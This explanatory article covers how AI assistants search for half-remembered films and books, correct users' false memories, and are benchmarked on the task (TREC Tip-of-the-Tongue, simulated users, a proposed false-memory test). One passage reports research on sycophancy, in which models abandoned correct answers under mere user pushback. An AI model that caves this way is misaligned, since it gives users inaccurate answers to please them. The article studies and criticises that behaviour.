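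The assistant doesn't have to explain why the user made the mistake. A good explanation makes the correction easier to accept, especially if many people make the same mistake, such as remembering Mr. Monopoly with a monocle. But a language model can produce a convincing explanation for almost any mismatch, which could persuade the user to accept the wrong film, so the assistant should leave the explanation out if it doesn't have a good one. The explanation should be about costumes, such as "Most two-person costumes are horses", rather than about the user, because the assistant can't check a claim like "You're confusing it with another film".

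The sentence about the mismatch has to change with the kind of mismatch:

| Situation | What the assistant could say |
|---|---|
| The user was unsure, as with the "possibly Russian" film | "You thought it might be Russian. It's actually Polish." |
| The user named the wrong actor | "The actor is Bill Paxton, not Bill Pullman. People often mix them up." |
| The source doesn't mention the detail | "The summary I found doesn't say whether they kick anyone, but it's very short." |
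| The source may describe another version | "The version I checked has a different ending. There may be others." |
| Several details don't match | "This is the closest I've found, but the actor, the decade and the ending are all different." |

When the user hedged a detail that turns out to be wrong, the assistant is answering a question more than correcting a mistake, so it doesn't need to excuse the error. In the last row, the film is probably the wrong one, so the assistant shouldn't write "I think this is".

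### If the user accepts the film

Often the user will reply with something like "Yes! I could have sworn it was a horse." The assistant can leave it there.

Some users will agree that the assistant found the right film but still believe it had a horse in it. The assistant doesn't need to persuade them, because it has told them what the source shows and they can watch the scene. But if a user accepts the name of a medicine and insists on a different strength from the one on record, the assistant should repeat the correction and tell them to check the box or ask a pharmacist.

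### If the user insists on the detail

Suppose the user replies, "No, it was definitely a horse." The user knows best what they remember, but their memory doesn't determine what is in the film. The assistant can say, "In this film it's a wildebeest, so if you're sure about the horse, this may be the wrong film. I'll look for another." It shouldn't say "You're right, it's a horse", which is false, or "You're misremembering", which it doesn't know.

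The user's certainty should lower the film's chance of being right, but not by much. Suppose that chance was 95%, based partly on a 30% chance that someone who saw the wildebeest would remember a horse. If the user's certainty cuts that 30% to 10%, the film's odds fall by a factor of three, from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is still an 86% chance. The assistant should search again for a film with an actual horse costume and keep *Another Fine Mess* at the top of the list until it finds a better match.

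Language models have often backed down when users question their answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models changed their answers 46% of the time, on average, when the user simply asked "are you sure?" That figure comes from older models and depends partly on the test, since the wording of a challenge can change how often models give in.

Changing an answer can be correct, because the user may be right. *FIGS* (2026) separates giving in without new evidence from correcting an error after a valid challenge. It criticises SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, for counting both as sycophancy. SycEval challenges a model's answers in four increasingly forceful ways: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument, and a made-up citation.

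In a film search, a user might contradict the assistant by saying "It was definitely a horse." A claim of expertise, such as "I've seen every Laurel and Hardy film," is slightly stronger evidence, because an expert is less likely to miss the right film. A new detail that the assistant can check, such as "The horse's head falls off and a boy runs away with it," is far stronger evidence than either. If the user cites a web page, the assistant should open it, since the page may repeat a common mistake.

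The model also needs enough room to think before it replies to a challenge. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models that couldn't finish their reasoning seemed to have a single tendency to change their answers, right or wrong, so suppressing changes to right answers also suppressed changes to wrong ones, and vice versa. When the models had enough room, the two kinds of change became separate, and correcting mistakes became the larger effect.

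Whether challenging an assistant improves its answers overall depends on how often its first answer is right. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and challenges make it drop 10% of its right answers and fix 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would lose eight right ones and gain six. So an assistant that has checked a good source should look at it again before changing its answer.

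### If the user was right all along

A second look sometimes shows that the user was right. Suppose someone describes a science-fiction film in which a detective narrates the story and drives away through green mountains at the end with the woman he loves. The assistant suggests *Blade Runner*, but its source describes the 1992 director's cut, which has no narration and ends at a lift. The user saw the 1982 theatrical version, which has both the narration and the drive.

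Here the assistant should admit the mistake briefly: "You're right. The 1982 version ends that way, and I had checked the 1992 one." It should then change both details from contradicted to confirmed. Those details may now be among the best evidence in the request because they point to one version of the film.

Books can also differ between editions. Until the 1980s, American editions of *A Clockwork Orange* left out the last chapter, in which Alex starts to grow out of violence, so two readers can disagree about the ending and both be right. Dubbing can change the language of a film and sometimes the characters' names. The user who thought *On the Silver Globe* was "possibly Russian" might have heard a Russian voice-over. Before an assistant calls a detail wrong, it should find out which version its source describes and whether there are others.

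The voice study may contain an example. Participants had to find a book called "The something Factor", which was presumably *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 bestseller about intelligence that caused a furious argument about race. But two books called *The g Factor*, by Christopher Brand and Arthur Jensen, also came out in the 1990s and caused controversy on the same subject. If the person who first asked the question had read one of these, an assistant that said "You probably mean *The Bell Curve*" would have corrected a true memory. A safer reply would have mentioned all three books.

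Sources can also be wrong. Plot summaries on the web are often written by volunteers, who rely on memory and copy from each other. If the user insists and the detail matters, the assistant should look for an independent source, such as the subtitles or the film itself.

### When no such item seems to exist

Many people remember a 1990s film called *Shazaam*, in which the comedian Sinbad plays a genie. Nobody has produced a copy, and Sinbad says he never made it. The basketball player Shaquille O'Neal plays a genie in a 1996 film called *Kazaam*. In 2017 the comedy site CollegeHumor filmed a fake scene from *Shazaam* with Sinbad as an April Fools' joke, so an assistant that searches for the film can find what looks like footage.

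An assistant could reply, "I couldn't find a film called *Shazaam*, and Sinbad has said he never made one. The closest match is *Kazaam* (1996), with Shaquille O'Neal as the genie. Could it have been that?" This tells the user everything the assistant knows. "That film doesn't exist" would probably be true, but it wouldn't help the user find the film, and it would suggest that they made the whole thing up when they may well have seen a different film about a genie.

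For most requests, telling the user "It doesn't exist" would also overstate what the search has shown. A failed search is strong evidence that an item doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose that, before searching, there is a 90% chance that the item exists more or less as described. If it is a Hollywood film, a thorough search might find it 99% of the time, so a failure cuts the chance that it exists to about 8%. If it is a sketch from local television, the search might find it only 40% of the time, so a failure still leaves an 84% chance.

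Even enormous collections miss things. When Jung and Gonen rechecked a sample of the names they had failed to find in their document collection, 6.9% had close variants in use. The collection also contains nothing newer than 2023. Jung and Gonen add that web search makes chatbots more likely to decline questions about invented names, because the search finds nothing. They warn that the same could happen with real things in languages other than English. If a search engine covers a Nigerian television series badly, a chatbot could tell a user who half remembers it that it never existed.

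More often, the item exists but one of the details is wrong. If the user seems to have merged two films, such as *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*, the assistant can say that it found no film with both of the scenes the user described, and then name the film each one comes from.

"I couldn't find it" is more useful when the assistant says where it looked. For example, the user may know that the item was a television advert and that a film database wouldn't list it. Naming the source also lets the assistant be more definite when the source is complete. If a name is missing from a country's official register of licensed medicines, the assistant can say that no medicine is licensed there under that name. The user may still have the name slightly wrong, or may have bought the medicine abroad.

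## How well systems find the item and how to test them

An assistant has to find the item before it can correct anything. The Tip-of-the-Tongue track at TREC is the main public test of how often search systems find the right item. Research teams run their systems on the same requests and submit a ranked list of Wikipedia pages for each one. The organisers check where the right page appears in each list.

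### The track from 2023 to 2026

| Year | Requests | Wikipedia pages | Best score | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 150 film requests from the forum I Remember This Movie | 232,000 | 0.555 | 0.139 |
| 2024 | 150 from the forum and 450 by a language model, on films, celebrities and landmarks | 3.2 million | 0.816 | 0.148 |
| 2025 | 172 from the forum, 150 by assessors shown pictures and 300 by language models, on 53 kinds of item | 6.4 million | 0.682 | 0.170 |

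The best score fell between 2024 and 2025, but this doesn't show that systems got worse, because the test also changed. The 2025 track had twice as many pages and far more kinds of item. Language models wrote 48% of its requests, down from 75% in 2024. Systems did much better on model-written requests in 2024, according to Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues in *Overview of the TREC 2024 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track*.

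For 2026, the organisers took the task to NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, and made it multilingual, with separate collections in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English.

The 300 model-written requests in the 2025 track cover topics as varied as clouds and cheeses. GPT-4o wrote half of them and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, wrote the rest. For the 150 picture-based requests, assessors looked at images of films, celebrities and landmarks. When they recognised something but couldn't name it, they described it as if asking for help, then checked its Wikipedia page to confirm it was what they had in mind.

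He et al., who designed this procedure, also found that people who thought they knew the name were wrong 12% of the time for celebrities, 21% for films and 72% for landmarks (59 of 82). An assistant should therefore be especially wary when a user names a landmark, even if the user expresses no doubt.

For 61 of 118 landmark requests, people wrote the request and then found that the Wikipedia page was about something else. TREC used only confirmed requests, so its test leaves out people who had mistaken one thing for another, although an assistant will meet such users.

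### How the scoring works

The official measure is called normalised discounted cumulative gain. It simplifies when a request has only one right answer. If the right page is at position *rank* in a system's list, the system scores

1 / log₂(1 + rank)

A page ranked first scores 1, second 0.63, third 0.5, tenth 0.29 and thousandth 0.10. A missing page scores zero. The system's overall score is its average across all requests.

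This measure gives some credit for results that no user would scroll down to. BM25's score of 0.170 in 2025 drops to 0.122 if only the first ten places count, so more than a quarter of it came from results below tenth place. For the best system, that share was only 4%.

Ranking the right page low in the list can still be useful if another program re-ranks the results. But an assistant usually names one item or a few, so the share of requests with the right page in first place matters more. Arguello and colleagues don't report that share for 2025, but the averages they do report limit it to the range in the last column of this table.

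| System in 2025 | Official score | Right page in first 1,000 | Right page in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run, from a team at Ricoh | 0.682 | 91% | 45% to 60% |
| Several searches pooled, then re-ranked by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.411 | 66% | 28% to 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash naming titles unaided | 0.296 | 35% | 22% to 26% |
| BM25 | 0.170 | 49% | 10% at most |

An assistant that gave only the top result of the best system would be right about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for Gemini alone. When Gemini's list included the right item, that item was usually at or near the top, so Gemini's main weakness was leaving the right item off the list.

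These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and an assistant built on a current model would probably do better. But results from simply asking a language model for titles had improved little by 2025. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 0.262 and had the right film among its suggestions for 37% of requests. That result isn't directly comparable with the later one, because GPT-4 only had to name films.

The BM25 scores also depend on the software. In 2025, the organisers ran BM25 in two standard packages, which scored 0.170 and 0.103. The gap was wider on the 2024 requests, at 0.392 against 0.143, according to TREC's guidelines. A claim that a system beats BM25 therefore means little unless its developers say which package they used.

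### How the best systems worked

The winning team describes its system in Li, Zhang and colleagues' *SRCB at TREC 2025*. It has five main steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, turns the request into a list of cues. The prompt asks for every detail, "however imprecise", and tells the model not to guess the answer.
2. A semantic search finds the 2,000 pages closest in meaning to the cues. For film requests, it searches only about 500,000 pages related to films.
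3. A smaller model judges whether each page fits the cues, and the system sorts the pages by its judgements.
4. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 suggest up to ten more items from memory. The system adds those that have a page in the collection.
5. Large language models compare the leading candidates with one another and put them in their final order. For films, GPT-5 orders the top four.

The team added the fourth step because the right page often lacked details that the user remembered. A language model may have been trained on reviews or discussions that describe a scene Wikipedia doesn't mention. Adding titles from DeepSeek-R1 in this step raised the score of the team's simplest run only modestly, from 0.646 to 0.670. Most of the team's lead over other teams therefore came from its search and re-ranking models, which it had trained for this task.

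For each training request, Li and colleagues made three altered copies of the cue list: one with an unimportant cue deleted, one with a cue replaced by a synonym, and one with a cue replaced by something misleading. A model trained this way has to learn to find the right page even when one cue contradicts it, as an assistant must when a user misremembers a detail. But the paper doesn't compare training with and without the misleading copies, so we don't know how much they helped.

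The pooled system from Zhou and colleagues came second. Gemini's score rose from 0.296 alone to 0.411 when it could also choose from search results. This fits the earlier finding that models can pick out correct answers they can't generate.

### What the scores leave out

The scores don't measure how well any system copes with false memories. The organisers' reports mention false memories as one reason these requests are difficult, but don't identify which cues are false or give separate scores for requests that contain one. TREC's 2023 sentence labels include hedges, failed searches and camera angles, but not false memories. The Yahoo! Answers corpus is a rare exception, because its annotators corrected the false memories they found.

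Arguello and colleagues suspected that false memories explained why some of the hardest requests in 2023 were difficult. In their comparisons, systems tended to score lower on requests that contained a hedge or mentioned a real person, which fits that idea. But the evidence is weak because only ten of the 150 requests had no hedge and only 13 mentioned a real person.

The model-written requests don't fill the gap. The 2025 prompt made adding "one or two plausible but incorrect details" optional, and nobody recorded which requests included them. The prompt also banned people's names, so these requests can't name the wrong actor, although mixed-up names were the main error in the Yahoo! Answers questions.

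The track also tests only part of an assistant's job. Each system gets a single message and can't ask the user questions. The collection always contains the answer, so a system never has to decide that it can't find one. Wrong pages lower the score only if they rank above the right page. Nobody checks whether a system could explain which details didn't match, so an assistant could get a high score and still wrongly tell users that they had remembered everything correctly.

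Some language models may also have been trained on the forum requests and their answers, which have been public since 2021. TREC bans teams from training on them, but a team using someone else's model can't always check what it was trained on. Teams were certain that 19 of the 30 runs in 2023 used no test data, but they weren't certain about any of the 16 runs in 2024. In 2025, only two teams were certain about their runs.

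One of the organisers' baselines suggests how large the effect could be. TREC's guidelines report that it scored 0.373 and 0.381 on two sets of requests from the same forum but only 0.050 on a third, with about 143 requests in each set. This is most likely because its training data included the first two sets. Leaked answers can't have helped most systems that much in 2025, though, because the forum requests were still the hardest of the three kinds on average.

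### Can a language model stand in for a forgetful user?

Researchers test systems with simulated requests because real ones with confirmed answers are scarce outside films, books and games. They give a language model a summary of a Wikipedia page and prompt it to write a request in the voice of someone who has half forgotten the subject.

Simulated requests can be too easy. In one from 2024, the simulated user can't remember the name of an actor who held a boombox over his head, played a hitman at his high-school reunion and appeared in a film about a plane full of convicts. Any one of those clues would identify John Cusack. A real user in the same test was looking for *Tommy Boy* but remembered only a man who runs to class, finds the door locked and sits down, and then sees someone else open the door beside it.

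The method explains much of the difference. A model given a Wikipedia summary mostly describes things that are on the page, so a search of Wikipedia has a good chance of finding that page. Real users describe whatever they remember, including scenes that no summary mentions.

An easy request can still help compare systems if better systems score higher on it. He et al. tested this by ranking 40 search systems on forum requests and again on simulated requests for the same films. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them.

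The table gives their results on the official type of measure, then the results from the 2025 track. I converted each tau into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Requests compared with forum requests | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Films, written by GPT-4o | 0.72 | 86% |
| Landmarks, written by GPT-4o | 0.70 | 85% |
| Celebrities and other people, written by GPT-4o | 0.57 | 78% |
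| Films, written by people shown pictures | 0.64 | 82% |
| All model-written requests in the 2025 track | 0.85 | 92% |
| All assessors' requests in the 2025 track | 0.70 | 85% |

Simulated requests are therefore a reasonable way to tell which of two search systems is better overall, at least for films. But the prompt matters a great deal. When GPT-4o got example requests but no Wikipedia summary, tau was only about 0.2.

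The agreement is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers tried 13 combinations of prompts and settings and chose one that did best on these same comparisons. They also included some search systems that they had damaged on purpose, which would rank near the bottom on almost any set of requests. For landmarks, they had only 22 forum requests to compare with.

Oddly, the requests that language models wrote reproduced the forum rankings better than those written by people, possibly because the assessors had just seen a picture. Someone describing a landmark they saw a minute ago may give fewer wrong details than someone describing a film from childhood, and may focus on how it looks.

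The simulations work less well in some languages. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, describe the 5,000 requests per language for the NTCIR task. With the best prompts, the average tau was 0.68 to 0.75 for Chinese, 0.62 to 0.73 for Korean, and only 0.52 to 0.54 for Japanese. When they found fewer than 150 real requests in a language, they added machine translations from English to reach that number, so the comparison may miss ways of describing things that English speakers don't share.

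Even perfect agreement on rankings wouldn't show that simulated users make realistic mistakes. Systems could rank in the same order on two sets of requests even if only one set contained false memories. A technique can also help on simulated requests and do almost nothing on more realistic ones, as Sotic and Kamps found when they removed hedges.

### Tests of complete assistants

Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections, a 2025 benchmark of 573 requests, is closer to what an assistant does because it asks for one answer instead of a thousand pages, and the system may need to search the web, examine an image or use other tools. People got 98% of the answers right on average, while the best system got about 56%. The system's score is from early 2025, and assistants have since become much better at using search tools, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of what they can do now. Most of the requests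 are in English, although some of the answers are in documents in other languages.

In DETOUR, the 2026 benchmark that includes deliberate errors, the agent has to identify the item by questioning a second model that simulates the person with the memory. Leading models found about 36% of the items when the test included images, audio and video as well as text. The conversation makes DETOUR a better test of asking questions than the TREC track. But the simulated user has no real memory to distort, so the benchmark can't show whether a leading question would have changed what a person remembered.

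Both benchmarks mainly measure whether the system finds the answer. An assistant also needs to avoid rejecting true details and to tell the user about false ones, so it needs a different kind of test.

### A test for false memories

Developers could test an assistant by changing one cue at a time in requests that people have already solved. They would first check each cue against the correct item and mark it as true, false or impossible to verify. They would then leave the user's own false memories in the request and alter only the cues marked true.

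The changes should resemble mistakes that people make. For the Laurel and Hardy request, they might look like this:

| Type of cue | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | It had Laurel and Hardy in it | It had Abbott and Costello in it |
| Date | It was from about 1930 | It was from about 1950 |
| Plot event | The two in the costume kick people | People kick the two in the costume |
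| Visual detail | They escape on a bicycle | They escape on a motorbike |

Each version, true or false, would come in a confident form ("it was definitely a motorbike") and a hedged form ("I think it was a motorbike"). If only the false versions were hedged, an assistant could do well by distrusting every hedge, even though many hedged details are true.

Developers should also run the request without the cue as a baseline. Comparing the baseline with the true-cue result shows how much the assistant gains from a correct memory, and comparing it with the false-cue result shows how much it loses from a wrong one. Xia and colleagues used a similar design in their first-letter experiment.

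These invented results show how the comparison would expose the two opposite mistakes described at the start, taking every cue as fact and ignoring doubtful ones:

| Assistant | Finds the film with no name given | With the right actor | With the wrong actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the name as fact | 50% | 75% | 15% |
| Ignores the name | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighs the name | 50% | 72% | 45% |

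Which assistant is best depends on how often users are right. If they name the right actor 70% of the time, the assistant that treats the name as uncertain evidence finds 64% of the films, the one that treats it as fact finds 57%, and the one that ignores it finds 50%. But if users are right 95% of the time, the assistant that treats the name as fact does slightly better than the one that treats it as uncertain, finding 72% of the films instead of 71%. A test in which half the names are false would therefore favor assistants that give the name too little weight. Developers should report the results for true and false cues separately, then combine them using a realistic error rate for each type of cue.

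Few requests include a name, so developers need to create test cases that do. They can add the right actor's name to one copy of a request and a plausible wrong name to another, and use the original as the version with no name.

#### Controls and requests with no answer

Developers should send some of the unaltered requests to the assistant more than once, because its answers vary between attempts. Xia and colleagues gave models 20 more tries at English words they had failed to produce in 21 tries, and the models produced about 11% of the words with no extra help. Without repeats, developers might attribute a lucky second attempt to a changed cue.

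Using the same requests in every condition also makes the test more precise. Suppose an assistant finds 70% of 200 films from the unaltered requests and 60% after one cue in each is made false. If it misses 24 films it had found before and finds four it had missed, the drop is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. With two separate sets of 200 requests, the margin would be about 9 points, and the drop would be barely distinguishable from chance variation.

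The test also needs requests that have no findable answer. Volunteers could describe home videos or unpublished stories, which no database lists. Developers shouldn't simply invent a plot, because a real film may happen to fit it. The assistant should respond to these requests by saying that it hasn't found the item, though it may offer a near miss if it labels it as one.

An assistant with web access might find the original forum thread and copy the answer. Developers should block such threads and use requests posted after the model's training data ends. They should also reword every version of a request to the same degree, so that an altered cue isn't the only sentence in a different style.

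#### What to count

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Items found | The share of requests for which the assistant's first answer is right, and the share for which any of its first three is |
| Invented answers | Titles that don't exist, and real titles with scenes that the script or the film itself shows they don't have |
| True cues wrongly rejected | The share of true cues that the assistant calls wrong. "I couldn't confirm this" doesn't count |
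| False cues left unmentioned | The share of right answers to altered requests that don't mention the mismatch |
| Questions asked | The average number per request, and the share that contain a detail the user hadn't given |

Developers have to read these measures together because an assistant can score well on any one of them while serving users poorly. It would catch every false cue if it called all cues wrong, and it would never invent an item if it never named one. It could also find more items by asking 20 questions, but that would exhaust most users.

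The number of questions is also hard to interpret without knowing whether they helped. Developers could run each request twice, once with questions allowed and once without, and measure how many more items the assistant finds per question.

A program can supply the user's replies. It should have a list of what the user remembers, including the false cue, but not the title, because a language model that knows the title might reveal details the user never remembered. If asked about anything not on the list, the program should usually reply "I don't remember" and sometimes give a wrong answer, since people also make mistakes when asked about minor details.

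In at least some runs, the simulated user should stick to the false cue when the assistant questions it. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the assistant keeps the right film near the top when a user insists on a wrong detail.

Testing whether the assistant changes people's memories requires real people. Researchers could show volunteers short, obscure films without their titles and ask them to describe the films some weeks later. Some volunteers would then search with the assistant while others waited, and everyone would describe the films again before seeing the answer. If the people who used the assistant added more false details than those who waited, especially details the assistant had mentioned first, its questions would need rewriting, even if they had helped it find more films.
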